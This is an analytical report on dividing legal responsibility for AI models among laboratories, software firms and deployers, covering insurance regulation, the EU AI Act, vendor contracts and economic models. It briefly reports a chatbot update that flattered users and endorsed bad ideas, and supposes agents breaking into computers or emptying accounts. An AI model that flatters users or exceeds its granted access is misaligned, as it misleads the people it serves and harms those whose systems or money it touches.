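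The letters contain little evidence of how many suppliers would leave. The threat to leave is more believable from an AI laboratory that earns little from insurance than from a supplier whose business is insurance. ZestyAI, which sells property-risk models, supported the framework and told regulators that it already held a rating organisation licence or an equivalent in nearly every state. Insurance Services Office, a large supplier of insurance data and models, also accepted registration but wanted a single national process. It calculated that if 800 suppliers each registered in 54 jurisdictions, regulators would receive more than 43,000 registrations.

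A few insurers did ask for more information from their suppliers. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose member companies cover one in three Americans, asked regulators to support standard disclosures from developers, such as model cards, so that insurers could check and monitor what they buy. It also wanted suppliers to tell insurers about any concerns regulators raised about the suppliers' products. NAMIC suggested legal protection for insurers' access to suppliers' information, so that insurers could do their own audits. These requests address the gap directly and would leave the insurer responsible.

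Microsoft wanted regulators to exempt providers of general-purpose models and keep dealing with insurers. It argued that a provider may not know that a customer is an insurer or that the customer uses the model to set prices. As with Microsoft's similar argument about the EU's AI Act, this justifies not asking the provider about a particular price, but not exempting it from questions about training and testing. Microsoft proposed instead that contracts give insurers and their regulators the right to audit suppliers, though small insurers would again have less bargaining power.

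Microsoft also warned that insurers might be running 36,000 to 80,000 models. That figure multiplies the number of insurers by the number of models each one uses, so it counts a popular model once for every insurer that buys it. The number of suppliers would be far smaller. Direct supervision is also less novel than Microsoft suggested when it called the plan unprecedented, since states already license rating organisations and British regulators have powers over critical suppliers to banks.

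Consumer representatives to the NAIC asked for a broader scheme, in which every supplier that does business with an insurer would fill in a simple national registration form, regardless of its size or how the insurer used its product. A supplier may not know how its customers use a model, and it would not need to know in order to register. But the scheme would also cover many companies that pose no risk to policyholders.

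### A voluntary registry with a penalty for silence

Jason Lapham of Colorado, who chairs the working group, replied that the comments misinterpreted what regulators intended, according to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing*. The group still narrowed the plan in March 2026, when it agreed to focus on a registry and to start with pricing and underwriting, as the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) records.

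The NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), published for comment on 8 July, makes registration voluntary and covers only property and casualty insurance, such as home and car policies. Suppliers that register would describe their controls, name the insurers that buy their products, report significant changes and commit to answering regulators' questions by set deadlines. If a supplier, registered or not, withholds requested information, a state regulator could bar insurers from using its model in that state.

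The table compares the main requests in the February letters with the July draft.

| Request | Made by | In the July draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Make registration voluntary | American Council of Life Insurers; Committee of Annuity Insurers | Yes, but regulators may bar a model if its supplier withholds information |
| Cover only pricing and underwriting | NAMIC; Insurance Services Office | Yes, as a first phase |
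| Leave out suppliers of data | American Council of Life Insurers; LexisNexis Risk Solutions | No |
| Leave out general-purpose models | Microsoft; AHIP, for health insurers | Largely; it covers models made or distributed for pricing or underwriting |
| Create one national registry | Insurance Services Office; LexisNexis; consumer representatives | Yes |
| Let insurers rely on regulators' approval of a supplier | Committee of Annuity Insurers; AHIP | No; insurers must still do their own checks |
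| Standard disclosures from developers to insurers | Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | No; suppliers send documents to a registry for regulators |
| Register all suppliers to insurers | Consumer representatives | No |

The working group changed its draft after receiving these letters, which is fairly good evidence that they mattered. But insurers and suppliers asked for many of the same changes, and some regulators had doubts of their own, so the letters are not enough to determine whose objections were decisive.

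The July draft drew 11 more comment letters. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), commenters repeatedly objected to the yearly certificate, in which a senior person at the supplier must confirm that its models comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them. Suppliers said they cannot control this. They have a point, because a lawful model can produce unlawful prices if an insurer applies it to the wrong customers. A certificate about the supplier's own testing and documents would match what it controls. Others questioned whether registration was really voluntary if regulators could bar a model, and whether every state could keep trade secrets confidential.

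Lapham hoped to have the framework ready for possible adoption at the NAIC's autumn meeting, and the NAIC's *Third-Party Data and Models (H) Working Group* (2026) page lists a session for 16 November. Adoption would not by itself bind suppliers. States would still have to implement the framework, and some may need new laws, for instance to protect suppliers' confidential information.

### Whether oversight adds a responsible party

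In February AHIP, the health insurers' association, asked regulators whether a supplier would be accountable for complying with insurance law once a regulator had approved it. Under the July draft, insurers "remain fully responsible". As written, the draft would therefore let regulators question suppliers as well as insurers, without relieving insurers of responsibility.

New Hampshire's insurance department feared that practice would be different, and opposed registration partly because it might weaken the "perceived responsibility" of insurers for the products they sell. The fear was reasonable, since the Committee of Annuity Insurers asked in its letter that insurers be able to rely on a regulator's approval and save the cost of some of their own checks. Suppose a regulator approves a model that estimates the condition of roofs from aerial photographs, after reviewing tests on suburban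 houses. An insurer that then uses the model for farm buildings without further testing could charge many customers the wrong price, because the regulator did not review that use.

Maryland's regulators had the opposite concern and suggested that the framework state more clearly that an insurer can face sanctions if its supplier fails to provide data or a certificate on time. That would push insurers to choose cooperative suppliers, but it would also punish them for failures they may be unable to prevent. The July draft divides the consequences more evenly, since the supplier loses sales if regulators bar a model and the insurer can no longer use it. But a large supplier might tolerate losing one state, whereas a small insurer that operates only there would have to replace the model.

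Doctors face a comparable choice between the AMA's principle, which would keep developers liable to patients, and the RISE Act, which would shield many developers from that liability. Neither the insurers' framework nor the RISE Act gives an injured person a new claim against a supplier. But the framework lets a public authority demand information that a customer could not get, while the RISE Act relies on developers to publish it voluntarily.

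Doctors and insurers probably lobby differently partly because of who chooses the tools. An insurer selects its supplier, negotiates the contract and profits from more accurate prices, so it has reason to protect its access to the best models even if it remains liable for them. An employed doctor often does none of these things but can still lose their licence.

Doctors have long complained about insurers that refuse to pay for care they have ordered, so they also have an interest in how regulators treat insurers' suppliers. The December draft covered the systems that health insurers use to review whether a treatment is necessary, but the July draft leaves those systems for a later phase.

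## Does the split match who can control a model's behaviour?

A law can give a company a duty it lacks the means to carry out. New York City requires employers to audit hiring software even though the vendor may refuse to cooperate, and American insurance regulators hold insurers responsible for models that suppliers will not explain. Responsibility matches control better when the company with the duty also knows about the fault and can correct it.

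### Who holds each means of control

In the hiring example, three companies share control over the ranking a recruiter sees. The table assumes the laboratory runs the model on its own servers and the software firm uses it over the internet. System instructions are the standing text that guides the model's behaviour in a product. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task.

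| Means of control | Laboratory (model provider) | Software firm (system provider) | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Full control | None | None |
| Safety testing | Can test the model from inside before release | Can test the model's answers within the product | Can test results for its own applicants |
| Model updates | Decides what changes and when old versions end | Can stay on an old version while the laboratory offers it | Depends on the firm |
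| Fine-tuning | Decides whether customers may do it | Can do it if the laboratory allows | Rarely has access |
| System instructions | Trains the model to follow or refuse them | Writes them | Can add job criteria |
| Data supplied | Little control | Decides what the product accepts | Chooses what to enter |
| Decision thresholds | None | Sets the default | Sets the cut-off score |
| Human review | None | Designs the page that reviewers see | Chooses, trains and gives time to reviewers |

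Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a compliance checklist for a product of this kind. They warn that an update to the laboratory's model could produce unfair scores, and suggest that the software firm control which version it uses, watch for unusual results and keep a fallback. These precautions let the firm notice and avoid a bad update, but only the laboratory can repair the model.

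A firm that downloads an open model has more control. It can retrain the model and keep the same version for as long as it likes. It must also install any correction itself, so a fault that the laboratory has fixed may remain in other companies' products for years.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later, and afterwards acknowledged that it had not tested specifically for this behaviour before release. A business whose staff used ChatGPT could warn them or tell them to stop using it, but could not restore the earlier version.

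The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its recruitment software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The regulator said this had excluded more than 200 qualified applicants. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023. The alleged age rule needed no AI, but an employer could add the same rule to a product built on a language model, and the model's provider could not correct it by making the model fairer.

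### What buyers can find out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of public information about their main models. The average score was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. The researchers changed which companies they assessed and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, so the lower score does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The table shows some of the information that a software firm or deployer might want.

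| Information | Companies that published it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes | 13 |
| The risks considered during development | 9 |
| Results of the company's own risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of whether its safety measures work | 3 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

The last item matters because a model trained on the test questions can score higher than its ability warrants. At least six companies also did not explain how they number and retire model versions, which makes it harder for customers to know whether they are still using the model they tested.

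Secrecy is partly a choice, since IBM scored 95 on the index while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were generally more open. A large bank may also get further information under a confidentiality agreement, which the index does not measure. The index covers the models of spring 2025, so it is weak evidence about any particular model on sale now.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may hold back risk results because publishing them could invite lawsuits. If so, liability could make them more careful but less open. A duty to publish test results would address this only if the law also required the tests. Otherwise a company could avoid bad results by not looking for them, as it can under Colorado's duty to disclose known limitations.

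Information also fails to reach model makers. IBM and Writer, which both sell to businesses, told the researchers they lacked information about how much their customers used the models and for what. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this for high-risk products. Fabiano explains that the software firm must keep monitoring its product after sale, and that deployers may supply some of the data. This duty does not apply to a laboratory that sells only the underlying model.

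The AI Act also gives regulators more information than it gives software firms. Punzi and colleagues point out that a laboratory must record how it trained its model and why it made its main design choices, but must show these details only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The software firm gets shorter, more general documents, even though the firm must show that the hiring product meets the Act's requirements. The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers largely keeps this difference. The AI Office had still not published its voluntary contract terms when the researchers wrote in November 2026.

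The firm can test a model by submitting invented résumés that differ only in the applicant's background, or by removing a detail from a résumé and seeing how the score changes. If the model is open, the firm can also examine which features influenced the score. Experiments on a closed model may show that it treats two groups differently without showing why, and the firm needs the reason to judge whether new instructions will solve the problem or merely hide it. The researchers have not yet tested their checklist in real use.

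Open models often come with poor records of their origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Only 7.1% had training datasets listed in the standard data fields, and 29.6% had an entry for the model they were based on. For some of the others, this information may be in the accompanying text.

Better records would help only customers who read them. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who build software with them. Only 31.4% of the software builders traced a model's origins beyond the model it was directly based on, so most would miss a fault introduced in an earlier one. When choosing a model, 25% of the builders considered it critical to know the base model, compared with 48.8%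 of the publishers. About 5% of the invited software builders replied, so the figures are only a rough guide.

### What supply contracts leave with the customer

A customer that cannot inspect a model might accept the risk if the supplier promised to pay for faults. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, an undated article for a Stanford law centre, compares AI vendors' contracts with those for online software generally, using data from TermScout, which rates and certifies contracts. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* adds the market average for intellectual-property claims.

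| Contract term | AI vendors | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Promises that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Indemnifies the customer against others' intellectual-property claims | 33% | 58% |

Liability caps were common in software contracts before AI, and AI vendors differ little from other software vendors in this respect. The larger difference is that AI vendors rarely promise that their product will work as described or comply with the law. Mack does not say how many AI contracts the sample contained or how high the caps were. A cap of $10 million would protect most retailers well, but a cap of one year's fees might not.

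*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) found a similar pattern in 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers generally let users own the output but made them responsible for checking that it was correct and lawful. OpenAI offered to indemnify some business customers for output, unless they had disabled or ignored relevant safety features. That exception matches who has control, because the customer decides whether to leave the features on. The general rule matches control less well when an AI agent makes a long series of changes without supervision, because the terms treat everything the agent does as the user's own act.

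Very small businesses may have even less protection if they rely on consumer accounts. For *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None promised accurate output or a set level of performance, and all let the provider change the service without notice. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that more expensive business plans can offer higher liability caps, so a company's protection depends partly on what it can afford.

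### What it costs to fix a flaw in the model or in the product's use

Suppose a flaw in a laboratory's model is expected to cause $5,000 of harm at each of 1,000 deployers, or $5 million in total. The laboratory can remove the flaw for $1 million. The deployers could instead work around it for $3,000 each, or $3 million in total, for instance by paying staff to recheck the affected decisions.

| Who must pay for the harm | What happens | Total cost |
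|---|---|---|
| Nobody | The flaw remains, and the injured people bear the loss | $5 million |
| Deployers | Each spends $3,000 to avoid paying $5,000 | $3 million |
| Laboratory | It spends $1 million to avoid paying $5 million | $1 million |

If the deployers are liable, they could in principle pay the laboratory $1,000 each to remove the flaw, and each would save $2,000. But no deployer would pay the whole $1 million, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. They may not know about one another. A trade association could negotiate for them, but it would first have to know that its members shared the problem.

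The laboratory saves money by removing the flaw if it expects to pay for more than 20% of the $5 million in harm, while a deployer saves money by working around the flaw if it expects to pay for more than 60% of its own $5,000.

A rule that divides fault accurately can still fail to prevent harm if too few people can prove their claims. If courts assign 30% of the fault to the laboratory and 70% to the deployers, and everyone harmed is compensated, both have enough reason to act. If only half of the harm is compensated, the laboratory expects to pay for 15% of the total and the deployers 35%. Neither then saves money by acting, and the full $5 million of harm continues.

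Contracts can have the same effect. Suppose a laboratory could remove a flaw for $1 million, and 1,000 deployers each pay it $800 a year under contracts that cap what they can recover from it at one year's fees. If the injured people sue only the deployers, the laboratory risks at most $800,000, so it leaves the flaw in place and the deployers spend $3 million on workarounds.

Sometimes it costs less for deployers to work around a fault than for the laboratory to fix it. If only 300 deployers used the model for this task, their workarounds would cost $900,000, less than the laboratory's repair. A flaw that matters only in an unusual use may be better left to the companies that use the model that way, provided they know about the flaw.

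The answer also changes if the flaw is in one deployer's own data. Suppose one retailer gives its hiring product old staff records that cause it to underrate older applicants. The expected harm is again $5,000, and the retailer can correct the records for $3,000. If the retailer is liable, it saves $2,000 by correcting them.

The laboratory cannot see the records. If it were liable and could inspect each of its 1,000 customers' data for $500, it would have to spend $500,000 to find a flaw that causes $5,000 of harm. It would be cheaper to charge each customer another $5 and leave the flaw alone. The older applicants would still miss out on jobs, and 999 other companies would help pay for one retailer's mistake.

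### How a weak rule for the downstream firm can reduce safety

The cost example assumes that each party takes the others' behaviour as given. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a case in which one company can anticipate how a rule will affect another. The model includes a regulator, a "generalist" that builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. In the hiring example, the software firm is the specialist. A bank that adapts a model for itself would also be one.

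The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist decides how much safety to build into the model, and the specialist can add more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Either company can abandon the project, in which case neither earns anything.

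In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and the product earns revenue equal to its final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds. If they share revenue equally, their profits are:

Generalist: 0.5 × final safety − (generalist's contribution)²

Specialist: 0.5 × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than it earns. Final safety is therefore 0.50.

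If the regulator requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the generalist can contribute nothing, because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist is left with a tiny profit, which is better than abandoning the project. The generalist loses a little revenue but saves its entire safety budget. The table gives the results from the researchers' formulas, with revenue shared equally in every case.

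| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the specialist only | Minimums of 0.50 for the generalist and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist's contribution | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Specialist's contribution | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Generalist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.2450 | 0.2500 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.2500 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but a weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum of 0.40, the generalist still earns more by contributing nothing, and final safety falls to 0.40. A minimum at or above the unregulated level of 0.50 cannot reduce safety, although the specialist may still have to contribute most of it. At 0.60, for example, the generalist contributes only about 0.05.

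Safety rules that apply to both the model provider and the deployer can increase safety and both companies' profits. Without a rule, each would like the other to invest more in safety but cannot rely on it to do so. A legal minimum lets each rely on the other to invest at least that much. This might explain why some companies ask for regulation, though they could also want rules that their competitors would struggle to meet.

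Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule for the specialist alone will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where companies choose between safety and performance. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- The specialist can replace any safety work that the generalist leaves out.
- The generalist knows that the specialist will obey the rule.
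- The regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum.
- The specialist cannot switch to a competitor's model.

The first assumption is the most doubtful for AI. A software firm can filter a model's answers or add human checks, but it cannot repeat the laboratory's training. If the firm could not make up for a less safe model, it might have to abandon the product, so the laboratory would have a reason to keep investing in safety. Competition could also weaken the effect, since a laboratory that cut its safety work might lose customers to a more careful one. The theoretical model covers minimum standards and does not show how companies would respond to lawsuits. It supports giving duties to both companies, but it does not show whether a particular duty in the AI Act or Colorado's law is too weak.

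### Could liability stop useful releases or make deployers careless?

The case against making laboratories liable is strongest for useful models that they give away. Suppose a free model is worth $8,000 to each of 1,000 deployers and causes $5,000 of harm at each that nobody can prevent at a reasonable cost. The model does $3 million more good than harm. If the laboratory had to pay for the harm, it would pay $5 million and earn nothing from the model, so it would probably withdraw it.

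A laboratory that sells its model could raise the price by $5,000 per customer to cover the harm, and each deployer would still be $3,000 better off. If the model were worth only $4,000 to each deployer, they would refuse the higher price and the model would disappear, which would be a good result because the model did more harm than good. The risk to useful releases therefore depends largely on whether the provider can charge for the harm. California's courts had a similar worry about how AB 1018 would affect risk-assessment tools from universities and non-profits.

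It is reasonable to fear that deployers will be careless if the provider has to pay for everything. The retailer in the data example would then have no financial reason to spend $3,000 correcting its records. Laufer and colleagues warn that rules covering only general-purpose providers could give a "free pass" to companies that put models to dangerous uses. This is a reason to keep deployers liable for their own faults, but not to release providers from theirs. Under joint and several liability, a careless deployer still bears its own share, as long as it can pay.

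### Duty, knowledge and power under the main laws

The table applies the test to the main rules. "Power" means the ability to correct the cause of the harm, not just to stop using the product, which almost any deployer can do.

| Rule | Who is responsible | Does that party have the knowledge? | Does it have the power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk products | Mainly the software firm | About its product; only partly about the model | Over the product, but not the model's training |
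| EU AI Act: deployers' duties | Deployer | Yes, about its own use | Yes, over its own use |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer and maker of a defective component | Usually | Usually |
| English hospitals' duty to patients | Hospital, even for a supplier's fault | Often not | Not over the supplier's software |
| UK self-driving cars: safety duties | Company named in the authorisation | Yes | Yes |
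| New York City's hiring law | Employer | Only if the vendor cooperates | Over its settings, but not the software |
| Colorado's 2026 liability rule | Developer and deployer, each for its own fault | Partly; developers need not test | Usually, except for faults in a laboratory's model |
| US insurance regulators' bulletin | Insurer | Often not, if the supplier refuses to explain | Over its own use, but not the supplier's model |
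| California's SB 53 | Largest laboratories | Yes, or they can run the tests | Yes, before release |
| RISE Act (federal bill) | Mainly the doctor or other professional | More than now | No; the developer has it but would usually be immune |

The self-driving car rules best match liability to control, because one company must answer for how the car drives and can change it. The Product Liability Directive also matches them well, but it does not cover an applicant who is refused a job or a loan. New York City's law and the RISE Act match them badly, because each leaves responsibility mainly with someone who cannot correct the software.

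A liability rule that poorly matches who can control a model's behaviour is not always a bad rule. An English patient can sue the hospital without finding out which software company made the mistake, and the hospital did choose the supplier. The rule works less well when the hospital cannot recover what it pays the patient from the company at fault.

The AI Act matches the table of control more closely than most of these laws do, because it gives different duties to the laboratory, the software firm and the deployer. Fabiano argues that its rules on changing roles make accountability follow control. That is true when a deployer turns a chatbot into a hiring tool, since the deployer chose the new purpose. But the deployer then takes on a provider's duties without gaining any control over the model's training. If the chatbot's terms forbid such uses, the deployer also gains no right to the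 chatbot company's help.

Colorado's liability rule divides the cost by fault, which suits cases where a flawed product and a careless employer both contributed to the harm. It works less well when the fault lies in a general-purpose model, because the laboratory that built the model usually falls outside the law. None of the rules in the table requires a laboratory to test a general-purpose model for bias in hiring or lending before selling it. Depending on the law, the software firm may have to test its own product, but it must work around any fault it finds in the model or persuade the laboratory to correct it.

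### Biased decisions and dangerous models

Whether a deployer should share responsibility also depends on the kind of harm. A biased hiring decision can result from the model, the product's design, the retailer's cut-off score or all three. The retailer can best see the outcome because it knows whom it interviewed. It can compare results across groups of applicants and overturn a decision before anyone loses out on a job. It therefore makes sense for the retailer to have some duties even if the bias began with the model provider.

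Deployers have much less control over a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or its tendency to break into other companies' computers during a task. Either problem can appear in any product built on the model, and a retailer that tests the model on résumés would not find it. Asking 1,000 retailers to run specialist weapons tests would be expensive, and most would do them badly. The laboratory that built the model can run the tests once and then retrain the model or decide not to release it. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models and California's SB 53 follow this reasoning.

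Laufer and colleagues combine all these dangers in a single safety score. They also assume that a specialist can add whatever safety is missing. This is more plausible for a biased ranking, which a firm can check and correct, than for a model that can plan a cyberattack.

Deployers still control what an AI agent can access. A retailer can limit the damage a hiring agent could do by letting it read only résumés. Giving the agent the company's passwords and access to its payment system as well creates a risk that the model provider may not know about. If the agent then empties an account, the provider may be responsible for how the model behaved and the retailer for giving it access.

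Liability alone is also a weaker deterrent for the largest disasters. A laboratory with $2 billion in assets cannot pay for $10 billion of damage, so it has little financial reason to worry about the last $8 billion. Safety duties that apply before release do not depend on whether the laboratory could pay afterwards. They matter even more for open models, because a laboratory cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.
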